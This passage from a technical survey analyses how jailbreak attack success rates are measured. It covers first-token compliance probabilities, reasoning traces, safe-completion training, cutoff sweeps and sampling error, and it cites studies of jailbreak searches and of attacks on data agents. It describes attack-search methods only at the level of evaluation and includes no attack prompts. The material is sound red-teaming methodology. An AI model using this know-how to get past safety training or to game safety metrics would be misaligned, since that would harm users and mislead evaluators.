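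If $a$ and $b$ are the same for every prompt, the formula can also estimate the real success rate for a whole test set from its average compliance mass. The four earlier prompts have an average compliance mass of 0.51. With $a = 0.48$ and $b = 0.02$, the expected rate of real success is about 25%, half the ASR(0.5) of 50%.

### Measured values

Zhang and colleagues published the numbers needed to apply the formula to real replies. They searched for refusal phrases, so the share of replies without a refusing opening replaces $P_C$. The last column is the judged success rate.

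| Model | No refusal in the opening | $a$ | $b$ | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2% | 6.7% | 0.38% | 4.69% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31.3% | 9.7% | 0.17% | 3.16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.7% | 33.4% | 0.57% | 1.77% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.7% | 8.1% | 0.00% | 0.22% |

For Qwen, the formula gives 0.037 × 0.334 + 0.963 × 0.0057, or 1.8%, which matches the measured rate. For the smaller Llama, the rate of non-refusing openings is almost 15 times the rate of real success. Most of its replies neither refused the request nor carried it out. They typically only discussed whether it was a problem, as the defence had asked.

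The models are in the same order in the first and last columns, but the distances between them are very different. The smaller Llama is 18 times as vulnerable as Qwen when judged by openings and 2.6 times as vulnerable when judged by whole replies.

The value of $a$ also depends on what counts as success. Zhang and colleagues graded the successful replies by severity, and only 12.2% of those from the smaller Llama contained specific, usable instructions. If success requires such instructions, $a$ for this model falls from 6.7% to about 0.8%.

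### Why the rates change from one attack to the next

The data give little reason to expect values of $a$ and $b$ measured for one attack to hold for another. Even with the same attack on the same model, $a$ changed when a defence was added. When Zhang and colleagues ran the attack on the smaller Llama without the defence, none of its replies opened with a refusal and 49.95% succeeded, so $a$ was about 0.50. With the defence, $a$ was 0.067.

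An attack aimed specifically at the opening is likely to have a low $a$. Li and colleagues' search stopped as soon as the logit gap turned negative, so it selected prompts for their effect on the first token and not for producing a complete or harmful answer. An attack that makes the model more willing throughout the reply could change the first token by the same amount and have a much higher rate of real success.

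Attacks that make the model less capable, or that produce empty replies as the translation attack did, also lower $a$. An attack that makes the model refuse first and then answer raises $b$, as in Kumar and Ahuja's two-part reply.

These differences can reverse a comparison between attacks. Suppose one attack has a compliance mass of 0.8 on every prompt and an $a$ of 0.3, while a second has a mass of 0.5 and an $a$ of 0.6. With $b = 0.02$ for both, the first succeeds 24% of the time and the second 31%. The first-token criterion gives both attacks a success rate of 100% at a cutoff of 0.5. At a cutoff of 0.6, it gives the first attack 100% and the second 0%, even though the second succeeds more often.

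The choice of token list also affects $a$ and $b$. $a$ is an average over the tokens in the compliant set, weighted by their probabilities. If replies that open with "Here" usually contain an answer and those that open with "Sure" often don't, an attack that moves probability from "Here" to "Sure" lowers $a$ without changing the compliance mass. If the list is short, direct answers that open with words such as "The" fall outside the compliant set and raise $b$.

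Training can also change how well the first token predicts the rest of the reply. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that start with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, which extended the effect of safety training to later tokens. For a model trained this way, a compliant first token should be weaker evidence that the refusal was bypassed.

A pilot experiment by Li and colleagues produced a more worrying mismatch. After they fine-tuned models on the preferred replies in a public safety dataset, the models refused only 8–17% of harmful prompts. The preferred replies were often just the less harmful of two answers, so the models had learned to answer. Yet the researchers' search flipped the first-token decision on only 25–55% of the prompts it tried, down from 78–92% before fine-tuning. Anyone who tracked only this rate would have concluded that training had made the models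 safer.

Researchers therefore need to estimate $a$ and $b$ separately for each attack, model and set of decoding conditions. An estimate of $a$ near 0.48 has a standard error of about 0.05 if it is based on 100 independent labelled replies with compliant openings. Estimating $b$ takes more replies because $b$ is so low. If none of 300 replies with other openings is a success, the data are still compatible with a $b$ of up to about 1%, which may matter when nearly every reply opens with a refusal.

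### The same problem in multiple-choice tests

Researchers found a similar mismatch earlier in tests of knowledge and opinion. Multiple-choice tests often take the option letter with the highest first-token probability as the model's answer. *"My Answer is C"* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared these answers with the ones the models wrote. In the worst results, the two disagreed in more than 60% of cases. Models with a lot of conversational or safety training were especially affected, and the mismatch remained when the prompt told the model to start with an option letter.

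This is partly because chat models often begin with "Sure" or decline to answer, so the option letters together may have very little probability. If "A" has a probability of 0.02 and "B" has 0.01, the test result is "A", even though 97% of the probability is on other tokens. The logit gap has the same weakness because it compares the top token on each list, however improbable both are. The compliance mass avoids this mistake because its cutoff is absolute, but like the other two measures, it relies on the first token predicting the written answer.

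### Following the balance over several tokens

One remedy is to keep measuring after the first token. Park and colleagues compute a margin at every step $t$ as the model writes:

$$S_t = \mu_{\mathrm{comply}}(t) - \mu_{\mathrm{refuse}}(t)$$

$\mu_{\mathrm{comply}}(t)$ is the average of the ten highest logits among listed compliance tokens, and $\mu_{\mathrm{refuse}}(t)$ is the same average for refusal tokens. A positive margin favours compliance. The series of margins is then summarized, for instance by the average of the first five or by when the margin first turns negative.

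They tested these summaries on the 720 replies, using Llama Guard 3 to judge which attacks had succeeded. The average over the first five tokens predicted success with an AUC of 0.771, and the time of the first negative margin with an AUC of 0.784. A statistical model trained on 13 features of the series reached 0.826.

These values aren't higher than Li and colleagues' pooled 0.84, but the comparison isn't fair. Li and colleagues predicted whether a model would refuse, while Park and colleagues predicted whether an attack would succeed, on different models and prompts. Predicting success is probably harder, since replies that neither refuse nor help also count as failures. The reversals are better evidence for looking past the first token. By the estimate above, about 174 failed attacks and 22 successful ones started with a margin that favoured compliance and then favoured refusal on average,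 so almost nine in ten attacks with this switch failed.

The number of tokens needed depends on the reply. In two Mistral replies to the same question, the margin turned negative at token 5 in the failed attack and at token 42 in the successful one. A five-token window includes only the first change, which happens to classify both replies correctly. The same window would miss a refusal that began at token 42.

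The method still takes little compute, since five tokens are about 1% of a 512-token completion. It requires the logits of every listed token at every step, and Park and colleagues note that the short lists of top tokens some services return aren't sufficient. It also relies on fixed word lists, which worked poorly for one of the four models. A margin between compliance and refusal tokens, however many tokens it covers, can't detect a reply that agrees to the request but contains nothing useful.

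## Does the criterion work for models that reason first or answer in part?

Reasoning models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A marker ends the trace, and the answer follows. A researcher could therefore apply the first-token criterion to the first token of the trace or to the first token of the answer. The usual method, a single forward pass on the templated prompt, gives the distribution for the trace. (If the template leaves the model to write the marker that opens the trace, that marker will have nearly all the probability, and the result is no use at all.)

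### "Okay" before a refusal

The first token of a reasoning trace is rarely a recognizable sign of refusal or compliance. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled many replies to harmful prompts from two small models, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model. The vast majority of replies began with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. In the final layer, "Okay" had a probability of 0.55 and "Alright" 0.45, while the probability of the third most likely token, "I", rounded to zero.

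If the compliant set includes "Okay" and "Alright", the compliance mass at this position is about 1, so nearly every attack counts as a success. Nearly every attack counts as a failure if the set contains only "Sure" and "Here", because the mass is then about 0. Neither result is close to how these models behave. On a set of harmful requests without any attack, a safety classifier labelled 37.4% of the Llama-based model's replies and 49.2% of the Qwen-based model's replies as harmful.

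The opening word does affect what follows. When Yang and colleagues forced the trace to begin with "Safety", the two rates fell to 4.5% and 20.1%. But a word that the model writes almost every time can't help predict which replies will be refusals.

### What the hidden state reveals

The model's internal vector at the start of the trace is much more informative. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They generated one reply to each of 2,500 harmful and 6,750 harmless prompts. Four safety classifiers labelled the final answers, and an answer counted as a refusal if at least three classifiers labelled it as one. They then trained a logistic regression probe to predict the label from the final-layer vector at the first token of the trace.

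On prompts not seen in training, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers, was 76.3% to 87.8%. A similar probe that used only the text of the first token did little better than chance.

To get the logits, the model multiplies its final-layer vector by a fixed matrix. It can have quite different vectors on two prompts and still give "Okay" and "Alright" nearly all the probability on both, so the compliance mass would be about 1 each time. The difference might show up only among very unlikely tokens. For instance, "Sorry" might have a probability of 0.0001 on one prompt and 0.000001 on the other.

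The text probe used only the token the model generated, so Ri and colleagues' comparison doesn't rule out a useful signal in those tiny probabilities. A researcher would have to rank prompts by log-probability to use that signal, because a 0.5 cutoff would classify all the prompts the same way.

Ri and colleagues also call a fixed cutoff of 0.5 arbitrary for the output of their own probe, which may rank replies well but be poorly calibrated. They split the data into five parts and chose the cutoff $c$ for each part using the other four, by maximizing Youden's J:

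$$J(c) = \mathrm{sensitivity}(c) + \mathrm{specificity}(c) - 1$$

Sensitivity is the share of refusals that the probe identifies, and specificity is the share of compliant answers that it identifies.

A probe like this requires labelled replies from each model and access to its internals. The probe's errors, like a judge's, would also distort the measured success rate, especially when the true rate is low.

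Yang and colleagues compared three R1-style reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families, using 100 harmful prompts per pair. They measured how far each model's vectors pointed in directions associated with refusal, rather than the probability of a compliant first token. The reasoning models stayed fairly close to the chat models while processing the prompt, but their refusal signal dropped sharply at the first generated token. Relative to the average size of the scores, the gap between reasoning and chat models widened by 189% for the Llama pair, 100% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen pair and 20% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair.

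They call this a safety collapse, but the Llama-based reasoning model also showed a drop on harmless prompts. The smaller Qwen pair isn't an ideal comparison either, because its reasoning model was derived from a mathematics model, not from the pair's chat model. Because these figures are differences between averages, they don't show how accurately the drop would predict individual refusals.

The collapse is compatible with Ri and colleagues' result. If the refusal signal falls by the same amount on every prompt, its average is lower than in a chat model, but the prompts that end in a refusal can still be just as easy to distinguish from the others.

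### Averaging over reasoning traces

The first token of the answer can have a refusing or compliant form, so it is the better place to apply the criterion. But its distribution depends on the trace before it. Write $P_C(x, r)$ for the compliance mass at the start of the answer when the model has written trace $r$ in response to prompt $x$. The overall compliance mass is the average over all the traces the model might write, weighted by their probabilities:

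$$P_C(x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, P_C(x, r)$$

There are far too many possible traces to add up, so a researcher has to estimate the average:

1. Sample $M$ traces with the decoding settings under study.
2. After each trace, add the markers that end it and open the answer, and run one forward pass.
3. Add up the probabilities of the compliant tokens after each trace, and average the $M$ totals.

The standard error of the average over $M$ traces is $s/\sqrt{M}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of their compliance masses. Suppose eight traces give compliance masses of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.91, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The average is 0.49 and the standard error is 0.18, so eight traces are far too few to tell whether the true value reaches 0.5. None of the individual values is close to 0.5, because the model almost always complies after four of the traces and almost always refuses after the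 other four.

Ri and colleagues' data suggest that real traces also tend to determine whether the model refuses. They sampled eight traces per prompt, cut each one off at various points, and generated eight answers from each shortened trace. If a share $q$ of the answers from one shortened trace are refusals, the quantity $4q(1-q)$ is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Its average was below 0.2 for all four models when only the first 20% of each trace was kept. The average would be about 0.2 if 95% of the answers from each shortened trace agreed.

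Exact probabilities are therefore less valuable for reasoning models than for models that answer directly. If a prompt has an overall compliance mass of 0.5, scoring one sampled answer as 1 for a compliant opening and 0 otherwise gives a variance of 0.25. If 0.20 of that variance comes from differences between traces, averaging the exact compliance masses over eight traces gives a standard error of 0.16, compared with 0.18 for the share of compliant openings.

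Most of the saving in compute disappears too. If a reasoning trace has 4,000 tokens and the answer has 512, stopping at the first token of the answer saves only 11% of the generated tokens. Ri and colleagues allowed traces of up to 16,384 tokens. Stopping early still avoids running a judge.

Switching the reasoning off allows the first token to be read as usual, but it can change whether the model refuses. Ri and colleagues generated 32 replies per prompt with reasoning and 32 without. The majority outcome was the same with and without reasoning for 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. Reasoning tended to make GPT-OSS refuse more and the other three models comply more. A success rate measured without reasoning would therefore tend to be too high for GPT-OSS and too low for the others, even if the first token predicted the answer perfectly.

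Judging the text of the trace isn't a reliable substitute either. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Depending on the model, 71–92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the final answer.

### Models trained to answer in part

Many developers no longer want a flat refusal even when a request is unsafe. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to offer explanations and safer alternatives. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a polite refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

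It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which each reply earns a reward of

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is a score for helpfulness and $s$ is a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer with $h = 1$ and $s = 0$ earns nothing. A bare refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ earns 0.1, and a safe overview with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ earns 0.6. These scores are invented, but they show why training pushes the model towards partial answers.

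A compliant opening is much weaker evidence of a successful attack when the model was trained on safe completions. If a model can only refuse or comply fully, an opening such as "Here" suggests that it will provide what the prompt asked for. A model trained on safe completions may write "Here" and then give only the general overview its developer intended. For example, OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of well-known methods when a user asks which strategies car thieves find most effective.

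In the earlier formula for real success, partial answers lower $a$, the probability that a compliant opening leads to a successful attack. In a hypothetical case with a compliance mass of 0.9 and $b = 0.02$, reducing $a$ from 0.8 to 0.1 cuts the rate of real success from 72% to 9%, but the attack meets the first-token criterion in both cases.

Openings that refuse also become harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues quote GPT-5's reply to a technical question about igniting fireworks. The reply begins with "Sorry", declines to give figures, refers the user to safety standards, and offers to draft a checklist for vendors. The first-token criterion would probably count this as a failed attack, which is correct if success means obtaining the figures. But a refusal rate based on the opening would count the reply the same as a bare "I can't help with that."

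Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise similar models, one trained to refuse and one trained on safe completions, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. A judge rated the helpfulness of safe replies from 1, for a reply of no value such as a flat refusal, to 4, for a full answer. On malicious prompts, safe-completion training raised the average helpfulness score by more than one point, while the share of safe replies stayed about the same. The researchers didn't measure how the replies opened, so the effect on a first-token success rate is unknown. Their results do show that replies can become much less like flat refusals without becoming more dangerous.

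Even when these models give unsafe replies, the replies may be less harmful. Among unsafe replies to prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. The two models differ in many other ways, so GPT-5's training on safe completions may not explain the whole gap. To measure attacks on such models, a researcher needs at least three labels for whole replies: refusal, safe partial answer, and harmful answer.

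### When the provider withholds token probabilities

Researchers can't always read first-token probabilities from commercial models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, doesn't provide log probabilities, accept a custom temperature or top-p value, or support the setting that turns reasoning off. The November entry for GPT-6.2 doesn't mention log probabilities. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's main interfaces, states that parameter support varies between models, particularly newer reasoning models.

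Access to log probabilities from older models has been inconsistent. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that rules out log probabilities for reasoning models. Users still obtained some from models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and the requests they describe in detail had reasoning turned off. In one user's tests, three of four models returned a server error when the user requested more than one of the most likely tokens.

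A short list of top tokens gives only a range for the compliance mass. If the listed compliant tokens have a total probability of 0.42 and the listed refusal tokens have 0.38, any part of the remaining 0.20 could be compliant. The compliance mass is then between 0.42 and 0.62, so it could be above or below the 0.5 cutoff.

Some services accept decoding settings without applying them. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documentation, setting temperature or top-p in that mode has no effect and doesn't trigger an error. A researcher who sets the temperature to 0 might therefore report greedy decoding when the service was sampling.

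Without probabilities, a researcher can send the same prompt $n$ times and count the answers with a compliant opening. Each request to a reasoning model should produce a new trace, so the share of compliant openings estimates the average over traces even if the provider hides them. Taking all the answers from one trace would instead estimate the compliance mass for that trace alone. The standard error of the share is

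$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{P_C(1-P_C)}{n}}$$

For $P_C = 0.5$ and 100 openings, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/100} = 0.05$, so about 95% of estimates would fall between 0.4 and 0.6. If the true compliance mass is 0.55, an estimate from 100 openings will fall below the 0.5 cutoff, and so be misclassified, about 13% of the time. Halving the standard error to 0.025 takes 400 openings.

Most prompts may need far fewer samples. If the compliance mass were 0.5 or more, 20 non-compliant openings in a row would occur less than once in a million tries, so a researcher who sees such a run can safely stop sampling and record a failure. A few dozen openings are enough to show that a mass of 0.02 is below the cutoff, but a mass of 0.49 could take thousands.

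The estimate applies to the service's own decoding settings, which helps in measuring how the product behaves but makes comparisons with first-token probabilities from open models at temperature 1 unreliable. With a reasoning model, the researcher has also paid for a full trace each time, so letting the answers finish costs little more. A judge can then label the finished answers to estimate the probability of real success directly. The same standard error formula applies, but the judge's mistakes add further error.

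## How much do attack rates and rankings depend on the cutoff?

How much the cutoff affects an attack success rate depends on how many prompts have compliance masses near the cutoff. A prompt with a compliance mass of 0.49 counts as a failure at a cutoff of 0.5 but as a success at 0.45, while prompts at 0.02 and 0.98 are classified the same way at both cutoffs.

ASR(τ), the share of prompts that reach the cutoff, is 100% at a cutoff of 0 and can only stay level or fall as the cutoff rises, because a prompt that misses one cutoff also misses every higher one. Between two cutoffs $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, it falls by exactly the share of prompts that lie between them:

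$$\mathrm{ASR}(\tau_1) - \mathrm{ASR}(\tau_2) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\tau_1 \le P_C(x_i) < \tau_2\right]$$

The attack rate changes most with the cutoff where many prompts have masses close to it. The four prompts in the earlier examples have masses of 0.91, 0.62, 0.48 and 0.03, so the rate is 75% at a cutoff of 0.45, 50% at 0.5 and 25% at 0.65.

The cutoff matters little when the probability of a compliant first token is close to 0 or 1 for nearly all prompts. In the *SDialog* demonstration, tokens other than "I" had an average total probability of 0.05 on harmful requests, so their total can reach 0.25 on at most 20% of those requests. If every token except "I" counts as compliant, moving the cutoff from 0.25 to 0.75 changes the success rate by at most 20 percentage points. But those requests didn't include an attack. An attack that only partly works could leave many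 prompts with probabilities in the middle of the range, where the cutoff largely determines the success rate.

### A ranking that reverses

An invented example has two attacks, each tested on ten prompts. Attack A gives six prompts a compliance mass of 0.55 and four a mass of 0.05. Attack B gives five prompts a mass of 0.95 and five a mass of 0.05.

| Cutoff | ASR of attack A | ASR of attack B |
|---|---|---|
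| 0.3 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 50% |

A leads at a cutoff of 0.5 because a prompt with a probability of 0.55 counts as much as one at 0.95. Raising the cutoff to 0.6 eliminates all of A's successes and none of B's.

Which ranking is right depends on how the model is used, so a researcher has to decide which use matters before choosing a score. If the software samples one first token per prompt at temperature 1, B gets a compliant opening 50% of the time and A 35%. If an attacker can draw 20 times per prompt and needs only one compliant opening, A leads again, by 86% to 82%, because it has one more prompt that almost always yields a compliant opening within 20 draws.

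### The mean compliance mass

The figures of 35% and 50% for a single draw are the mean compliance masses of the two attacks. The mean needs no cutoff, and it equals the area under the ASR(τ) curve. To see why, take one prompt with mass $P$. It counts as a success at every cutoff from 0 to $P$ and as a failure at every higher one, so its contribution to the area is $P$. Averaging over all the prompts gives

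$$\int_0^1 \mathrm{ASR}(\tau)\,d\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\left[P_C(x_i) \ge \tau\right]d\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_C(x_i)$$

A's curve is at 100% up to a cutoff of 0.05 and at 60% from there to 0.55, so the area under it is 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.35. The area under B's curve is 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.50.

The mean gives equal weight to every cutoff from 0 to 1. A researcher who considers only a narrower range reasonable can average ASR(τ) over that range instead. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the average is 22.5% for A and 50% for B.

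The mean also doesn't show how the masses are spread out. With a mean of 0.35, ASR(0.5) could be 0%, if every prompt has a mass of 0.35, or as high as 70%, if seven in ten prompts have a mass of 0.5 and the rest have zero. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues similarly that, for attacks with many variants, one success rate is incomplete without information about how the rate varies among them. For the first-token criterion, a plot of ASR(τ) shows the whole distribution of compliance masses.

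### When a ranking holds at every cutoff

One attack does at least as well as another at every cutoff if its ASR(τ) curve never lies below the other's. If both attacks have the same number of prompts, you can check this by sorting each attack's compliance masses from highest to lowest and comparing them rank by rank. The first attack's curve never lies below the second's exactly when its mass is at least as large at every rank.

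If the condition holds, then whenever the other attack has $i$ prompts at or above a cutoff, this one has at least $i$ too. If it fails at position $i$, a cutoff equal to the other attack's $i$-th highest mass gives that attack at least $i$ successes and this one fewer than $i$. Neither A nor B meets the condition against the other, because B's highest mass is larger than A's (0.95 against 0.55) and A's sixth-highest is larger than B's (0.55 against 0.05). If A's six highest masses were 0.96 instead of 0.55, A would lead or tie at every cutoff.

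If one attack's rate is at least as high as another's at every cutoff, its mean compliance mass is also at least as high, and so is its rate of compliant openings over any number of draws. This is because both are averages of quantities that increase with the compliance mass. A higher mean doesn't guarantee a lead at every cutoff. B has a higher mean than A but a lower rate at 0.5. An attack that leads at every cutoff doesn't necessarily have more real success, because these rates measure only compliant openings.

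### Searches that stop at the cutoff

We would expect an automated search that stops as soon as it reaches 0.5 to produce masses just above the cutoff, like A's. If each step raises the compliance mass by at most 0.04, the mass is at least 0.50 but below 0.54 when the search stops, because it was below 0.50 one step earlier. If the search reaches the cutoff on 80 of 100 prompts, ASR(0.5) is 80% and ASR(0.54) is 0%.

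A curve computed from one run describes only the prompts that the search produced when aiming for 0.5. It doesn't show that this attack is useless at a cutoff of 0.6, because a few more search steps might have reached 0.6. To find out what the attack can do at that cutoff, a researcher has to run the search again with 0.6 as the target.

It would be equally unfair to compare its 80% at the original cutoff with the rate of an attack that didn't aim for that cutoff. The compliance mass determined when the search stopped, which partly explains the high success rate on that measure. Li and colleagues' search stopped when the logit gap turned negative, and fewer than half of the resulting replies were even partly harmful.

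Estimation errors make this worse. Suppose a service hides token probabilities, and a search estimates each candidate prompt's compliance mass from 20 sampled openings. A candidate with a true mass of 0.3 has a 4.8% chance of giving ten or more compliant openings, and so an estimate of at least 0.5. If the search tries up to 50 such candidates, there is about a 91% chance that at least one passes. The selected prompt would have only a 4.8% chance of passing again on 20 new openings.

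Nguyen and colleagues warn of the same problem with judges. Selecting among many replies can amplify a judge's false positives, and stopping once the judge accepts a reply can change which replies the model generates. They recommend validating the whole procedure, including the selection, instead of checking the judge on single replies.

An attack of this kind therefore needs a separate test measure. A much better test than reusing the compliance mass is to generate new replies and have them labeled by people or by a judge that the search never used. Kumar and Ahuja checked their method of restoring refusals in a similar way. Computing the same compliance mass again gives the same number, apart from rounding error. A different list of compliant tokens is only slightly better, since a change that makes "Sure" more likely may make "Certainly" more likely too.

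### Sampling error

Some differences between attacks are due only to the choice of test prompts. If an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 independently chosen prompts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.049$$

or about 5 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%. If another attack succeeds on 50 of 100 different prompts, the standard error of the 10-point difference is 7 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

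Testing both attacks on the same prompts often helps. If their verdicts differ on a share $d$ of the prompts, and $\delta$ is the difference between their success rates, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n}}$$

Suppose only the first attack succeeds on 15 of 100 prompts and only the second succeeds on 5. The first attack leads by 10 points, with a standard error of 4.4 points. If the counts were 40 and 30, the lead would be the same but the standard error would be 8.3 points. Testing both attacks on the same prompts therefore reduces the standard error only when they tend to succeed on the same prompts.

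These formulas assume that the researcher chose the cutoff in advance. Someone who tries many cutoffs and reports the one with the largest lead will tend to exaggerate that lead. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees, with probability at least 95%, that the measured ASR(τ) is within $\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$ of the true value at every cutoff simultaneously. This margin is 13.6 percentage points for 100 prompts and 4.3 points for 1,000.

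The mean compliance mass usually has a smaller standard error than ASR(τ), because it doesn't turn small differences near the cutoff into full successes and failures. If attack A were run on 100 prompts, with compliance masses in the same proportions as in its original ten, the standard error of the mean would be 0.024, about half that of ASR(0.5).

### Sweeps of a judge's cutoff

Researchers have varied cutoffs in published evaluations, but often on scores other than first-token probabilities. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, varied the cutoff on a judge's scores. They put the same harmful questions to several models in two formats, which they call complete and incomplete. The judge, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, rated each reply's harmfulness from 0 to 1, and a reply counted as a success if its score was above the cutoff.

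| Cutoff | Complete | Incomplete | Gap in points | Incomplete divided by complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.4% | 38.4% | 12.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 22.5% | 35.6% | 13.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 13.8% | 25.0% | 11.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 9.2% | 17.5% | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.0% | 0.4% | −0.6 | 0.4 |

(The gap at 0.2 differs slightly from the rates shown because of rounding.) Kim and colleagues conclude that the gap stays around 10 points and doesn't depend on a specific cutoff. The incomplete format does lead at every cutoff up to 0.8. It is less clear whether the effect is stable, because the gap shrinks from 12.0 to 8.3 points while the ratio between the two rates grows from 1.5 to 1.9.

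Success rates depend heavily on the cutoff. Kim and colleagues use a cutoff of 0 for their main results, and raising it to 0.5 would nearly halve the rate for complete prompts. A cutoff of 0 is also hard to reconcile with the judge's instructions, under which a score of up to 0.2 means the reply has no harmful content. Replies that score above 0 but no higher than 0.2 account for 3.9 percentage points of the 26.4% success rate for complete prompts.

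The gap vanishes at 0.9 because the judge rarely gives higher scores. Raising the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the rate for incomplete prompts from 17.5% to 0.4%. Kim and colleagues sensibly treat the results at 0.9 and above as too sparse to analyse.

Changing the judge affected the gap more than raising the cutoff from 0 to 0.8 did. In a separate comparison on one model, the gap was 30.4 points with the Gemma judge, 22.3 with human labels and 12.4 with OpenAI's moderation service, although the incomplete format had the higher attack rate in all three cases.

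Some judges have more than one published cutoff because the cutoffs separate different outcomes. Mu reports that JADES, a judge that scores replies, uses a cutoff of 0.25 when there are two labels, and cutoffs of 0.25 and 0.75 when there are three. In Mu's comparison with human labels, the two-label version counts partly successful replies as successes. The success rate at 0.25 would then measure how often an attack works at least partly, and the rate at 0.75 how often it works fully, so the two rates would not be estimates of the same quantity.

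### Sweeps of measured outcomes

*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tests attacks on data agents, which use a language model to query databases and run analysis code. The paper varies cutoffs on measured outcomes that don't involve first tokens or harmfulness ratings.

For attacks meant to waste resources, they divided the tokens or running time that an attack used by what a normal request used, and took the larger of the two ratios. Their main cutoff was a ratio of 5. They report success rates for four techniques, each with 25 attacks per system. Averaging the four gives these rates for the three most affected systems:

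| Cutoff on the ratio | LAMBDA | DeepAnalyze | DB-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 72% | 61% |
| 5 | 38% | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 25% | 25% | 13% |
| 20 | 15% | 8% | 3% |

LAMBDA has the highest rate at a cutoff of 2, DeepAnalyze at 5, and LAMBDA again at 20. Wang and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on a single threshold. That is true of their broader finding that both systems are more exposed than DB-GPT, but the order of LAMBDA and DeepAnalyze does depend on the cutoff.

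With 100 attacks per system, the reversal may be due to chance. DeepAnalyze leads by 3 points at a cutoff of 5 (standard error about 7 points), and LAMBDA leads by 7 points at a cutoff of 20 (standard error about 4.5 points). These standard errors are rough because the attacks came from five templates per technique, not from a random sample.

The cutoff made much less difference for attacks meant to produce a wrong answer. These were scored by the relative error between the system's answer and the false value the attacker wanted, so a smaller allowed error is a stricter test. When the allowed error shrank from 20% to 1%, DeepAnalyze's average success rate fell only from 72% to 68%, because its answers almost always either matched the attacker's value or missed it by a wide margin. All four open-source systems in the study ranked in the same order at each of the four cutoffs tested.

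### A sweep of a first-token cutoff

Jain and colleagues varied a cutoff on the first-token probability of a specially trained refusal token, but they measured refusals rather than attacks. Lowering the cutoff to 0.1 affected some kinds of request much more than others. Compared with ordinary sampling, the refusal rate rose from 99.5% to 100% on unsafe requests and from 87.8% to 93.8% on requests that treat the model as a person. It rose by 9.5 percentage points on requests the model should have answered.

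This is probably because unsafe requests already had refusal-token probabilities close to 1, while many of the others were in the range where the threshold matters. If so, changing the cutoff could alter an attack success rate a lot on borderline prompts but hardly at all on blatant ones, and the measure's sensitivity to the cutoff would differ between studies with different mixes of prompts.

To choose thresholds for individual types of refusal, Jain and colleagues ran one forward pass per request, treated the resulting refusal or response token as the label, and tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 without generating any replies. They selected 0.1 for two types of request, which raised the F1 score from 0.935 to 0.946 and barely changed the refusal rate on requests the model should have answered, from 11.6% to 11.9%. A sweep of first-token thresholds can thus find a useful cutoff, at least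 for tokens trained to indicate the type of reply.

Another of their experiments, on questions that depend on dates, shows a limit of such sweeps. The model's refusal rate on questions it should have answered did not fall below about 35% at any threshold. The threshold controls only when the software inserts the refusal token, and the model can still write a refusal without it. Raising a first-token cutoff can therefore reduce the share of prompts above it to zero, even though the model may still refuse some prompts.

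### When researchers can compare attack rates

Chouldechova and colleagues ask when a difference between two attack success rates is good evidence that one attack is more effective or one system is safer. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates the survival of future patients. Defining that probability requires a criterion for success, a population of harmful goals that the test prompts represent, and the conditions of the attack, including its resources.

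They give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must accurately measure its own probability (measurement validity). Comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would violate conceptual coherence, no matter how many patients took part.

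Their main example is a 2023 study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an existing attack. The new method generated 392 replies per prompt, eight from each of 49 decoding settings, and a scoring model picked the best one. The existing attack generated only one. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per reply gives a 98% chance of at least one success, so the 58-point difference is poor evidence that the new method is better.

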